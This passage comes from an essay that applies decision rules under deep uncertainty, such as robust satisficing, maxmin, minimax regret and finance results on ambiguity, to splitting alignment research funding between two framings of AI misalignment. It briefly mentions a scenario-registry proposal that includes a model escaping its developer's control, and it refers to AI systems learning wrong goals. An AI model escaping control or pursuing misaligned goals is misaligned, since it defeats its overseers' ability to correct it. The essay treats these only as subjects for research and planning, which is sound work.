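| 0.80 | 0.30 | 56–75% | fails | passes | fails |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 39–44% | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.80 | 0.35 | none | fails | fails | fails |

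In the last row, A and B would each need at least 56% of the money. With linear returns, even the original thresholds of 0.75 and 0.30 cannot both be met, since A would need 62.5% and B would need 50%. The funder would then have to lower a threshold, raise more money or find better projects.

When many splits pass, the rule doesn't determine which to choose. Ruling out splits that are worse in every state doesn't help, because moving money always improves the outcome under one framing and worsens it under the other. The funder could choose from the passing range by expected value. At p = 0.50 this gives 75/25. If the best guess is right, the overall chance of a good outcome is only 0.04 percentage points lower than with 80/20. But the requirement also achieves little in this case, since it moves just 5% of the budget.

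Most of the difficulty now lies in setting the thresholds rather than estimating the probabilities. A funder may find it easier to say what chance of success would be tolerable than how likely A is. But a 0.30 chance of success leaves a 70% chance of catastrophe, which nobody would call good enough except by comparison with what the budget can achieve.

### The case for robustness

Mogensen and Thorstad wrote one of the few philosophical examinations of robust satisficing. They begin with the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate policy, which was to make the best guess one can at the probabilities and maximise expected value. They object that the policy that looks best under that guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, under other probabilities that the evidence allows.

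The same objection applies to some rules that use a whole set of priors. Maxmin expected utility judges each option only by the most pessimistic prior, and alpha-maximin only by the two extreme priors. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine two tax policies that do equally well at the extremes, one of which does much better in between. That policy seems preferable, but alpha-maximin ranks the two as equal, and could rank the other higher if it were even slightly better at the extremes. A robust choice should do well under many of the priors, not just one or two.

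The word "many" is hard to define here because a range such as 0.25 to 0.75 contains infinitely many values of p. Saying that a split does well under most of them requires some way of measuring parts of the range. Savage pointed out that if this measure is a probability distribution over the priors, the funder is back to a single probability, as with the Bayesian's prior over priors.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a way out. Many philosophers hold that when the evidence is incomplete, no single prior is correct, and a reasonable person's state of mind is the whole set of priors. A probability distribution ranges over possibilities of which exactly one is true, so on this view a measure of how much of the set favours a split would not be the probability of anything.

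Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply is. Writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that there is a true value to know. RDM analysts also usually count futures rather than priors, and exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad think that this makes it harder to answer the charge that the method implicitly assigns probabilities. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta accepted a version of that charge in 1972, noting that their own measure of robustness was equivalent to giving every outcome the same probability and counting each as either acceptable or not.

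A funder who counts passes equally across framings is in effect treating the framings as equally likely. Requiring a split to pass under both framings avoids this problem, because the funder doesn't need to count passes. The problem returns when no split passes both tests. With thresholds of 0.80 and 0.35, for example, some splits pass only if A is correct and others pass only if B is.

### Why settle for good enough?

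Wanting a robust choice is not by itself a reason to settle for good enough. A funder could instead choose the split that is *best* under the largest part of the range. Martin Starr proposed this rule, the *domain criterion*, in the 1960s, and Lempert has cited it as an inspiration for robust satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Simon's defence of satisficing, that searching for the best option takes time and effort, doesn't apply once all the options are laid out for comparison.

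Their own defence comes from voting theory and treats each prior as a voter. Under the domain criterion, each prior votes only for its favourite option, as in an ordinary election. Under robust satisficing, each prior votes for every option it rates as satisfactory, as in approval voting. Ordinary elections can go wrong when similar candidates split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the subsidy, the 60% may divide evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most of the 60% would approve both versions, so the extra version would do no harm.

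Vote-splitting matters even more for policies than for candidates, because an analyst can divide one policy into any number of variants. The two-framing example is an extreme case. With diminishing returns, every value of p has a different best split, so the domain criterion can't choose between them. If a split is satisfactory when it gives at least a 50% overall chance of a good outcome, approval voting selects 56/44, which is satisfactory for 78% of the range of p. Info-gap theory led to the same split for the same reason. The 80/20 split is satisfactory for 76% of the range.

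Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that approval voting may be better than ordinary voting without being the best method available, and they see this as the main obstacle to their defence. The example supports their concern. If the splits competed in pairs, with each prior voting for the one it rated higher, 80/20 would beat every rival, because the middle prior, p = 0.50, rates it highest and a majority of the range would favour it in any pairing. This method avoids vote-splitting here without needing a threshold, and it gives the same answer as expected value.

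Another objection is that satisficing could permit a bad choice. The philosopher Michael Slote has argued that it is sometimes permissible to take a satisfactory option even when a better one is available without giving anything up. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that meeting the threshold can be necessary but not sufficient for a good choice, so a funder can still reject any option that is worse than another in every state of the world.

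Mogensen and Thorstad want RDM analysts to judge results against fixed thresholds instead of by regret. Analysts usually call a result satisfactory when its regret is small, but regret depends on which options are available. Suppose the funder accepts regrets of up to 10 percentage points, and someone then invents a programme that would raise the chance of a good outcome to 0.60 if B is correct. Every existing split now has a regret of at least 20 points under B, so they all fail, though none has become any worse. Fixed thresholds avoid this problem. Mogensen and Thorstad add that a result can be catastrophic even when nothing better was available, such as a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable and that nobody could have prevented. Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards.

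Neither kind of threshold is clearly better for the alignment funder. A single fixed threshold for both framings works badly because the world's prospects are much poorer if B is correct. A threshold of 0.30 would let the funder give A nothing. At 0.40, only the 0/100 split passes, which is the maximin choice, and above 0.40 no split passes. Separate thresholds, such as 0.75 for A and 0.30 for B, are more sensible, but the funder can set them only by looking at what is achievable under each framing, which brings back some of the reasoning behind regret. If the funder uses a regret limit instead and tightens it from 10 points to 8, only the 64/36 split passes, which is the minimax-regret choice.

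It is too early to tell from experience whether robust satisficing works. Mogensen and Thorstad note that planners have used these tools only recently, on decisions whose effects will take decades to appear, so the case for the rule has to rest mainly on argument.

### Proposals to use these methods for AI

Several writers have proposed bringing these methods to AI governance. An online series, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, introduces the simulation tools to AI governance researchers. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Companies and governments may never agree on the probability of a disaster, but they can disclose how they would respond to one. Mengesha recommends RDM as an alternative to contested forecasts and proposes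 a public "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would maintain a library of scenarios, such as a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority could look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

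Other proposals keep stress-testing but use fewer scenarios. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks advocates of a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and contends that many proposals run into problems at this stage. Writing a story takes much less work than simulation, but it tests the policy in only one future. RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course advanced AI takes, and on keeping its long-term options open.

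*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises planners to prepare for a range of futures instead of debating precise probabilities, and adds that planning for harder futures often produces tools that also work in easier ones. That may be true of emergency planning, but not of the two-framing example, where B is the harder case and money spent on B does nothing if A is correct. Real alignment research may be partly like emergency planning, since a tool such as interpretability can also help with oversight, but this is an empirical question.

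Two works deal more directly with alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls on alignment researchers to test their conclusions with scenario analysis and several models at once, as climate scientists do. It addresses how researchers report uncertainty, not how funders divide money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how an AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research, and customers. It finds that when much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, slowing capability research helps by giving that progress more time, while extra computing power for safety adds relatively little. But the model treats safety research as a single activity, so it can't help a funder choose between framings.

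Nobody appears to have published an RDM model for dividing money among approaches to alignment. The relationships would be the hardest part to supply. Robalino and Lempert could require their model to reproduce fifty years of economic history before using it to simulate the future, but there is no comparable record of grants reducing the danger from AI, so the results of thousands of simulations would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever built the model.

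Even a very small model can show which assumptions matter, though. We can generalize the formulas in the two-framing example by setting r(x) = x^k, where k = 0.5 gives the square root and k = 1 gives straight-line returns. With thresholds of 0.75 and 0.30, the 64/36 split and an even split both pass until k reaches about 0.68. Beyond that, the 64/36 split fails if B is correct, and the even split fails if A is correct. A 57/43 split passes until about 0.82, so it is the safer choice for a funder who is unsure how fast returns diminish. Above roughly 0.83, no split passes. The funder could learn something about k by comparing the results of past large and small grants, which is easier than determining which framing is correct.

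## Whether ambiguity calls for more spreading than probabilities alone

In the two-framing example, the rules recommend anything from the whole budget for framing A to nothing at all.

| Rule | Share to A, straight-line returns | Share to A, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, p = 0.50 | 100% | 80% |
| Shares matched to each framing's probability | 50% | 50% |
| Maximin, judging outcomes | 0% | 0% |
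| Maximin, judging the difference made | 33% | 20% |
| Maxmin expected utility, judging outcomes | 0% | 31% |
| Maxmin expected utility, judging the difference made | 33% | 31% |
| Alpha-maximin, α = 1/2 | 100% | 80% |
| Smooth model, η = 8, judging outcomes | 50% | 48% |
| Smooth model, η = 8, judging the difference made | 100% | 65% |
| Minimax regret | 67% | 64% |
| Minimax expected regret over the range | 83% | 75% |
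| Info-gap theory, target of 50% | 100% | 56% |
| Domain criterion | 100% | no answer |
| Robust satisficing, thresholds of 0.75 and 0.30 | no split passes | 39–75% |

A funder with excellent evidence that p, the probability of A, is exactly 0.50 would choose 100/0 or 80/20. Ambiguity calls for more spreading if a funder who can only narrow p to a range around 0.50 should choose a split closer to 50/50.

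Maximin and minimax regret can't show whether ambiguity calls for more spreading. In their basic forms they ignore probabilities, so they would recommend the same splits even if the probabilities were known, and any spreading they recommend is not a response to ambiguity. Maxmin expected utility and the smooth model are better tests, because both reduce to expected value when only one probability is reasonable.

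### When every prior favours the same framing

Suppose the funder narrows the range for p from 0.25–0.75 to 0.40–0.60, and returns are linear. At p = 0.40, giving everything to A adds 16 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, and giving everything to B adds 12. At p = 0.60, the figures are 24 and 8. A adds more under every prior in this range, so the remaining ambiguity about the odds doesn't affect the choice. The whole budget goes to A under expected value, maxmin expected utility, and the smooth model with any degree of ambiguity aversion.

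Ambiguity matters here only if the choice of prior within the range changes which framing is the better use of money, so the range has to extend below 1/3. A range from 0.40 to 0.60 does not meet this condition, even though the choice of prior within it changes which framing is more likely.

The next table shows A's share under maxmin expected utility as the range widens around 0.50.

| Range for p | Straight-line, judging outcomes | Straight-line, judging the difference | Diminishing, judging outcomes | Diminishing, judging the difference |
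|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 64% |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 0% | 33% | 42% | 42% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0% | 33% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 0% | 33% | 5% | 20% |
| 0 to 1 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 20% |

With diminishing returns, each value of p has its own best split, so even a narrow range changes the answer. As the range widens, the split becomes more even until the bottom of the range reaches 1/3, where it is 50/50, and then tilts towards B. If the funder judges outcomes, a range of 0.10 to 0.90 leads to a 5/95 split, which is more lopsided than the 80/20 split that a firm 0.50 would justify. Greater ambiguity moves money towards B in this example, and whether that counts as spreading depends on how much B already has.

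### Probabilities that constrain each other

A cautious funder may give all the money to one framing even when the priors disagree. If the priors range from 0.25 to 0.75 and returns are linear, a maxmin funder who judges outcomes gives everything to B, to insure against the case where the world's prospects are poorer. A simpler version of the example, without that difference in prospects, shows when a cautious funder would split the money.

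Let the whole budget add 40 points if it goes to the correct framing, whichever that is, and let the funder judge only the gain. Write P(A) and P(B) for the probabilities of the framings, each of which could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. If A gets a share x, the expected gain in points is

40 × [x P(A) + (1 − x) P(B)].

| Split | Gain if the probabilities vary freely | Gain if they must add up to 1 |
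|---|---|---|
| All to A | 10 to 30 | 10 to 30 |
| Even | 10 to 30 | 20 |
| All to B | 10 to 30 | 10 to 30 |

If nothing links the two probabilities, both could be 0.25, and an even split guarantees no more than backing one framing does. If exactly one framing is correct, a low P(A) means a high P(B), and an even split gains 20 points whatever the odds. In this second case, ambiguity is the only reason to hedge, because a funder with a firm 0.50 for each framing would expect 20 points from any split and have no reason to prefer the even one.

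The same reasoning covers alpha-maximin, which mixes the best and worst expected values. Let m be the midpoint of a split's possible expected gains and h half the distance between the lowest and the highest. With α as the weight on the best case, the split's value is

m − (1 − 2α)h.

When the probabilities vary freely, m and h for a split are weighted averages of the figures for all-A and all-B. The split's value is therefore also a weighted average and can't exceed the higher of the two. When the probabilities constrain each other, h is smaller than the weighted average. A funder with α below 1/2, who dislikes ambiguity, may then prefer to split even if all-A has a somewhat higher midpoint.

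The same point came up in an exchange on an online forum. The post *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* describes three charitable projects, each of which might do harm, and a portfolio of all three that is expected to benefit people, farmed animals and wild animals. A commenter objected that if the three kinds of benefit can be added together, the portfolio's worst case is a weighted average of the projects' worst cases. At least one project's worst case must then be no worse than the portfolio's, so the commenter asked why a funder shouldn't support only that project. The author agreed that this was true of the illustration, in which everything could go wrong at once, but replied that real projects need not behave that way.

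The two-framing example meets the condition because it stipulates that exactly one framing is correct. The condition can fail if neither framing might be correct. Suppose the funder can't rule out a probability of 0.50 for "neither". P(A) and P(B) could then both be 0.25, and in the simplified version an even split again guarantees only 10 points. The condition fails because the probability of "neither" is uncertain, not because it might be large. If that probability were known to be 0.20, P(A) and P(B) would have to add up to 0.80, and an even split would gain 16 points for certain.

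### The case for an even split under high ambiguity

A theorem from finance appears to give the strongest support for spreading. In *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011) try to explain why investors so often divide their money equally among assets, and why this does so well against more sophisticated strategies. They quote Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, who said he split his own contributions equally between bonds and equities to minimise his future regret.

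Their investor has a best guess about the joint distribution of the assets' returns but also takes seriously every distribution within a distance κ of it. The distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The investor chooses the portfolio with the lowest risk under the worst of these distributions. One measure of risk in the paper is the expected loss plus γ times its standard deviation, where γ is the investor's aversion to risk. Another is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. For a broad class of such measures, Pflug and colleagues prove that

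worst-case risk = ordinary risk + C × κ × ‖w‖.

Ordinary risk is the risk under the best guess, and C is a constant that depends on the risk measure. The last factor, ‖w‖, is the *norm* of the portfolio weights, which is higher when the weights are more concentrated. For the risk measure based on the standard deviation, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With two assets, putting everything into one gives a norm of 1, an 80/20 split gives 0.82, and an even split gives 0.71, the lowest possible value.

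The formula is easier to follow if we imagine an opponent who can worsen the assets' returns by a limited total amount. If the investor holds one asset, the opponent directs all the damage at it. If the investor holds two, the opponent has to damage both and does less harm overall. As κ grows, the formula's second term outweighs any difference in ordinary risk, so the best portfolio tends to an equal split. In a test on seven market indices, using weekly data from 2007 to 2010, the portfolio that minimised the average loss in the worst cases became exactly equally weighted at a radius of 0.026, compared with a theoretical bound of 0.073.

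The forum post *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* applies the theorem to charity. It argues that a donor who is similarly and deeply unsure about several charities should give about the same amount to each. Keeping the money is another option, so if its value is equally ambiguous, it should get only an equal share. The post uses this to argue against donors doing nothing because they can't tell what would help. A commenter asked why an even split should be better than backing one option at random if the options are indistinguishable. The post's author thought the reason might be that splitting reduces variance, in which case the result would matter only to risk-averse people.

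Risk aversion isn't needed to justify spreading. For the measure based on the standard deviation, C equals √(1 + γ²), so even if γ is zero and the investor cares only about the expected loss, C is still 1 and the penalty for concentration remains. A better explanation is the commenter's other suggestion, that damaging several options at once might use up more of the permitted distance. All the assets share one limit, so they can't all be as bad as each could be alone, much as probabilities constrain each other. If the opponent had a separate allowance of κ for each asset, every portfolio without short positions would lose the same amount, and there would be no reason to spread.

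The theorem applies less well to the alignment funder. At p = 0.50, spending the whole budget on A has an expected gain of 20 points, and spending it all on B has an expected gain of 10. The next table applies the formula to these two gains, assuming linear returns and no risk aversion, with κ measured in points.

| κ | Best share to A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 69% |
| 50 | 57% |
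| 100 | 54% |

The funder starts to spread money once κ passes 10, and the split moves slowly toward even as κ rises. At a κ of about 22, A's share is still 67%, but the worst case reduces the expected gains from both framings to zero. The opponent could push the funder closer to 50/50 only by making the grants harmful, which the example rules out. For any κ above about 22, every split has a guaranteed gain of zero, so the rule ranks them all equally.

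Limits on returns matter too. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that portfolios converge to equal weights whether returns can take any value or are limited only by an asset losing its whole value. The result no longer holds when returns have both a floor and a ceiling, the case that *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) considers. Once ambiguity is large enough in that case, the set of distributions includes every one that respects those limits, and the best choice is the maximin one, which puts everything into the asset with the highest floor. The funder's problem has both limits because the chance of a good outcome lies between 0 and 1.

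Unequal stakes also cause difficulty, because the theorem treats an error of a given size as equally plausible for each asset. If the stake on A is twice the stake on B, so that A's gain could be wrong by twice as much, the penalty would be proportional to √[(2x)² + (1 − x)²]. This is smallest when A gets 20% of the money, so growing ambiguity would push the allocation toward a 20/80 split rather than 50/50.

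Carassus and Wiesel (2023), in *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization*, published in a finance journal in 2025, extend the result from measures of risk to expected utility. They show that as the permitted distance grows, the best portfolio approaches the permitted portfolio with the smallest norm. If the investor must put at least a fixed amount into uncertain assets, that portfolio is an equal split. But if the investor may keep everything in cash, whose value is certain in the model, that portfolio invests nothing. The forum post's argument against inaction therefore fails for anyone who regards doing nothing as safe. An alignment funder who judges outcomes can't regard it as safe, since unspent money leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged, but a funder who judges the difference made can, since spending nothing certainly makes no difference. Such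 a funder would still spend in the example, where every grant does some good in expectation, but might not if they feared that some alignment research speeds up dangerous capabilities.

Carassus and Wiesel's proof needs a utility function defined for unlimited losses. They show that if utility falls without limit as losses grow, the worst-case value of every portfolio except cash falls without limit as ambiguity grows, so at infinite ambiguity no such portfolio is better than any other. The best portfolios approach the equal split as ambiguity grows, but its advantage over the others is undefined at infinite ambiguity.

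### Two ships with the same unknown risk

Ambiguity can also make spreading less valuable. *Risk, ambiguity, and the value of diversification* (Berger and Eeckhoudt, 2021) starts from an eighteenth-century example by Daniel Bernoulli. A merchant called Sempronius has goods abroad worth 8,000 ducats and can send them home on one ship or divide them between two. Each ship sinks with probability p, independently of the other.

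With one ship, Sempronius loses everything with probability p. With two, he loses everything with probability p² and half with probability 2p(1 − p). If W is his wealth when nothing sinks and u is his utility function, using two ships raises his expected utility by p(1 − p)K, where

K = 2u(W − 4,000) − u(W − 8,000) − u(W).

K is positive for anyone averse to risk, because they prefer losing half for certain to an even chance of losing everything or nothing. If p is known to be 1/2, the second ship is worth 1/4 of K.

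Now suppose one expert puts p at 3/4 and another at 1/4, and Sempronius trusts them equally. His average probability is still 1/2, but p(1 − p) is 3/16 according to either expert, so the value of using two ships falls from K/4 to 3K/16. It falls because both ships face the same unknown risk. Averaged over the experts, the chance that both sink is 5/16 instead of 1/4, so the second ship protects less against the loss of the first.

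The calculation so far assumes that Sempronius is neutral towards ambiguity. If he instead applies maxmin expected utility, he uses only the more pessimistic expert's estimate, and the value is again 3/16 of K. The smooth model gives the same figure when aversion to ambiguity is constant. If both experts put p above 1/2, aversion can lower the value further. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.9, for example, it falls from 0.165K under neutrality to 0.09K under maxmin. A risk-averse merchant still benefits from spreading, but aversion to ambiguity gives him no additional reason to do it.

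The framings differ from these ships in that exactly one framing is correct. A closer parallel is two ships of which exactly one will sink, where the probability that it is the first is disputed between 1/4 and 3/4. Dividing the goods equally then guarantees a loss of 4,000 ducats. The next table compares the value of dividing the goods in the two cases. In it, D = u(W) − u(W − 8,000) is the utility at stake.

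| Ships | p known to be 1/2 | Ambiguous, neutral | Ambiguous, maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink independently | 1/4 K | 3/16 K | 3/16 K |
| Exactly one sinks | 1/2 K | 1/2 K | 1/2 K + 1/4 D |

When exactly one ship sinks, ambiguity alone doesn't reduce the value of dividing the goods, and aversion to ambiguity adds a quarter of D to that value, even if K is zero. K is zero for the alignment funder because ordinary risk aversion doesn't affect the choice. With linear returns, all the hedging that ambiguity aversion produces comes from the equivalent of D.

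Some doubts about alignment research resemble the independent ships. A funder may not know whether outside grants achieve much, or whether small research groups can keep up with the AI companies. These doubts lower the value of work on both A and B, so dividing the money does not protect against them.

Theorists disagree about a third arrangement, a thought experiment by Larry Epstein that Berger and Eeckhoudt describe. Two urns hold unknown and unrelated mixtures of red and blue balls, and a bettor can place a whole bet on red from one urn or split it between the two. Epstein argued that splitting is no better, because neither urn hedges the other. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, who created the smooth model, replied that splitting makes the bettor less dependent on the contents of any one urn.

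The models differ in the same way. Suppose each urn independently has a 1/4 or 3/4 chance of red, with equal weight on both. Splitting gains nothing under maxmin, because both urns could have the 1/4 chance. In the smooth model with η = 8 and a prize of 1, the split bet is worth a sure 0.39, while the single bet is worth 0.33. The requirement that probabilities constrain each other therefore comes from rules that consider only the extremes. If doubts about two research programmes are unrelated, whether ambiguity favours funding both depends on which theory of ambiguity aversion the funder accepts.

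### When one option is more ambiguous than the other

Financial models that produce equal splits usually assume that every asset is equally ambiguous. Uppal and Wang (2003), in *Model Misspecification and Underdiversification*, let the investor trust some estimates more than others. They find that when ambiguity about the assets as a whole is high, small differences in ambiguity between individual stocks can make the portfolio far less diversified than the standard one.

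Markowitz recommended diversifying widely, whereas John Maynard Keynes preferred to put large sums in a few companies that he thought he understood. *Keynes Meets Markowitz* (Boyle, Garlappi and colleagues, 2010) derives both strategies from one model, in which the investor has a range for each asset's expected return and assumes the worst within it. The investor diversifies fully if the ranges are equally wide, but holds only the familiar assets, which have narrower ranges, if the widths differ enough.

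In a calculation based on American stock market figures, an investor puts 20% into a familiar stock if their range extends 0.75 standard deviations from the estimate for that stock and 1 standard deviation for the market. If the range for the market widens to 1.5 standard deviations, the investor puts everything into the familiar stock. If the range is 2 standard deviations for all assets, the investor buys no stocks.

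In the two-framing example, the probabilities of A and B are equally ambiguous, because P(B) is always 1 − P(A). But a funder could be much less sure how much good research on one of the framings would do. Suppose the stake on A is firmly 40 points, while the stake on B could be anywhere from 10 to 30, with 20 still the best guess. At p = 0.25 and with straight-line returns, giving everything to A adds 10 points, while giving everything to B adds only 7.5 in the worst case. A maxmin funder with the original range for p then gives the whole budget to A, whether judging outcomes or the difference made. Without the extra doubt, A would get nothing when judging outcomes and 33% when judging the difference made. The switch happens when the lowest reasonable stake on B drops below 13.3 points. With diminishing returns, the extra doubt raises A's share from 31% to 64%.

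Faulty rewards have caused visible problems for years, while the most dangerous wrongly learned goals may appear only in more capable systems. Research on those goals may therefore be harder to value. An ambiguity-averse funder would favour research on faulty rewards, which are better understood, and neglecting wrongly learned goals could keep them poorly understood.

Gollier examines a different choice, between one ambiguous asset and one safe asset. In his main illustration, the investor's holding of the ambiguous asset is

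μ / {a[σ² + (1 + b)τ²]},

where μ is the best estimate of the asset's expected return above the safe one, σ² is the ordinary variance of returns, τ² is the variance that represents doubt about the expected return, and a and b measure aversion to risk and to ambiguity. If σ² and τ² are equal, raising b from 0 to 2 halves the holding. Gollier can also construct cases where the holding rises. But he proves that it always falls if the possible distributions can be ranked in a particular way, with good returns becoming relatively more likely at each step from worse to better.

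Two-outcome gambles always meet that condition. In the two-framing example, the smooth model steadily cuts A's share when returns are linear and the funder judges outcomes. But cutting A's share doesn't necessarily spread the money more evenly, because the alignment funder can only move it to another framing, whereas Gollier's investor moves it into something safe. As the funder becomes more cautious, the allocation passes through an even split on the way to backing B alone.

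### Why the results differ

The findings do not contradict one another, because they answer questions about different situations.

| Work | How the options are related | How ambiguous they are | Result of more ambiguity or more aversion to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pflug and colleagues | one limit on total error, unlimited losses | equally | tends to an equal split |
| Carassus and Wiesel | one limit on total error, unlimited losses | equally | tends to an equal split, or to cash if allowed |
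| *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* | returns have floors and ceilings | anything within the limits | everything in the asset with the best worst case |
| Berger and Eeckhoudt | independent losses with the same unknown probability | equally | splitting is worth less, or no more |
| Uppal and Wang | many stocks | unequally | a less diversified portfolio |
| Boyle and colleagues | many assets, each with its own range | equally or unequally | full diversification if equal, familiar assets if very unequal |
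| Gollier | one uncertain asset and one safe one | only one is ambiguous | usually less of the uncertain asset |

The alignment funder's position partly resembles several of these rows. Mutually exclusive framings favour spreading, because they can't both be the wrong bet. Limited outcomes, unequal stakes and the poorer prospects under B are all reasons against an even split, and extra doubt about one line of research is a reason against funding it.

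The argument therefore depends on how far real framings exclude each other. If the reward can be faulty and the system can also learn the wrong goal from it, both dangers may be likely, or both unlikely. A maxmin funder can then no longer count on money for one framing being useful when money for the other isn't. If safety requires solving both problems, there is still a good case for funding both, but it applies equally to a funder with firm probabilities.

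How much spreading ambiguity can explain depends on the shape of returns. With linear returns, expected value never requires a split, so any hedging needs another justification. With diminishing returns, expected value already recommends an 80/20 split. If the stakes were equal and p = 0.50, it would recommend 50/50, which ambiguity could not make any more even.

In the original example with diminishing returns, a range of 0.40 to 0.60 for p moves the maxmin funder from an 80/20 split to 64/36. This raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.3 points if p is 0.40, but lowers it by 0.4 points if p is 0.50 and by 1 point if p is 0.60. A funder could easily gain or lose more than that by misjudging how quickly returns diminish. If returns followed a logarithm instead of a square root, for instance, a funder with a firm probability of 0.50 and no aversion to ambiguity would choose 67/33, which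 is close to the maxmin funder's split.

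## How the list of framings changes each rule's answer

The example uses two framings to keep the calculations simple, but a funder could list more. Hubinger's two routes to inner misalignment, through long-term tasks and through text prediction, could count as one framing or two. Under some rules, B gets more money if the two routes are listed separately.

### Splitting framing B

Suppose B turns out to be two framings, B1 and B2. They are equally likely, each has B's original stake of 0.20, and each benefits only from its own research. If B1 is correct and gets a share y of the budget, the chance of a good outcome is 0.20 + 0.20 r(y), and the same formula applies to B2. The funder's best guess is a probability of 0.50 for A and 0.25 each for B1 and B2.

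| Rule | B's share as one framing | B's total share as two |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | 67% |
| Minimax regret, straight-line returns | 33% | 40% |
| Minimax regret, diminishing returns | 36% | 45% |
| Expected value, diminishing returns | 20% | 11% |

An equal split depends only on the number of framings, so dividing B into B1 and B2 reduces A's share. Minimax regret also moves money away from A, because money for B1 doesn't help if B2 is correct. If returns are linear, keeping the old 67/33 split would give B1 and B2 a sixth of the budget each, and the regret if B1 is correct would be 16.7 points, up from 13.3 when B was a single framing. The funder therefore moves money from A to B1 and B2 until the regret is 16 points under every framing. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it makes this change even though B1 is only half as likely to be correct as B was.

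Under expected value, splitting B into two framings cuts its total claim on the budget by half relative to A's. Shares follow the square of probability times stake, so each part, with half the probability, has a quarter of B's old claim. With straight-line returns, B already got nothing before the split. The answer from maxmin expected utility can change even more sharply. With straight-line returns, the original range for p and outcomes as the test, B gets the whole budget as one framing and none of it as two. This is because the split lowers the value of p above which A is the better buy from 1/3 to 1/5, which is below the bottom of the range.

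The gap widens as the list grows. If B is split into ten equally likely framings, their combined share of the budget is 91% under an equal split, 61% under minimax regret with diminishing returns, and 2% under expected value. Splitting A instead has the opposite effect. With straight-line returns, two versions of A, each with a stake of 0.40, would receive the entire budget under minimax regret.

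### The same facts in two columns or three

Splitting B changed two things. The funder learned that research on one half of B does not help the other, and also made the bookkeeping change of giving each half its own column in the decision table. Putting B1 and B2 back in one column, while still assuming that research on one does not help the other, isolates the effect of the bookkeeping. With straight-line returns, giving B a share b of the budget then adds 0.10b to the average chance of a good outcome in the merged column. Minimax regret gives B 20% of the budget when the columns are merged and 40% when they are separate. With diminishing returns, it gives B 30% when they are merged and 45% when they are separate. Expected value gives B 11% either way, because the probabilities of the separate columns add up to the probability of the merged one.

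A funder who maximises expected value needs accurate facts, but can group the framings in any way that preserves those facts without changing the answer. Under minimax regret, the grouping determines where a fifth of the money goes, because it changes the benchmark against which regret is measured. If B has one column, the benchmark is someone who knows that B is correct but not which half of it, whereas splitting B into two columns makes the benchmark someone who also knows which half.

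Listing the same framing twice, however, does not change the answer under maximin or minimax regret. Both rules satisfy column duplication, an axiom that Puppe and Schlag (2006) discuss in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. It says that adding a state with the same outcomes as an existing one changes nothing. If the same research served B1 and B2 equally well, minimax regret would leave B's share at 33%, while an equal split would still raise it to 67%.

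The *Laplace rule* fails this test too. It gives every state the same probability and maximises expected value. Listing B twice lowers A's probability from 1/2 to 1/3, and with diminishing returns the best split moves from 80/20 to 50/50. Gustafsson replies in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (2022) that this objection would also rule out every plausible rival rule. His proof uses three options and three states with unknown probabilities.

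| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| g | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| h | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Option f has the same outcome in states 2 and 3, and so does g, so merging those states should not affect how f and g compare. Merging them leaves f with 2 and 1, and g with 1 and 2. These are mirror images, so someone who assigns no probabilities to the states should be indifferent between f and g. Swapping states 1 and 3 turns g into h, so that person should also be indifferent between g and h, and therefore between f and h. But h is never worse than f and is better in state 2. To avoid the contradiction, a rule must let the division of states affect its answer or violate another basic condition. Maximin and minimax regret both violate the condition that h must beat f, and minimax regret also lets additional options affect how the others compare.

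Puppe and Schlag also find a gap in the argument for maximin. The usual axioms, which go back to John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), single out maximin only if the possible results in different states overlap. The results in the two-framing example don't overlap, since the chance of a good outcome is at least 0.50 if A is correct and at most 0.40 if B is. A rule based only on the results if A is correct would satisfy the same axioms, so the axioms support giving everything to A as much as giving everything to B.

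### Proposals that nobody funds

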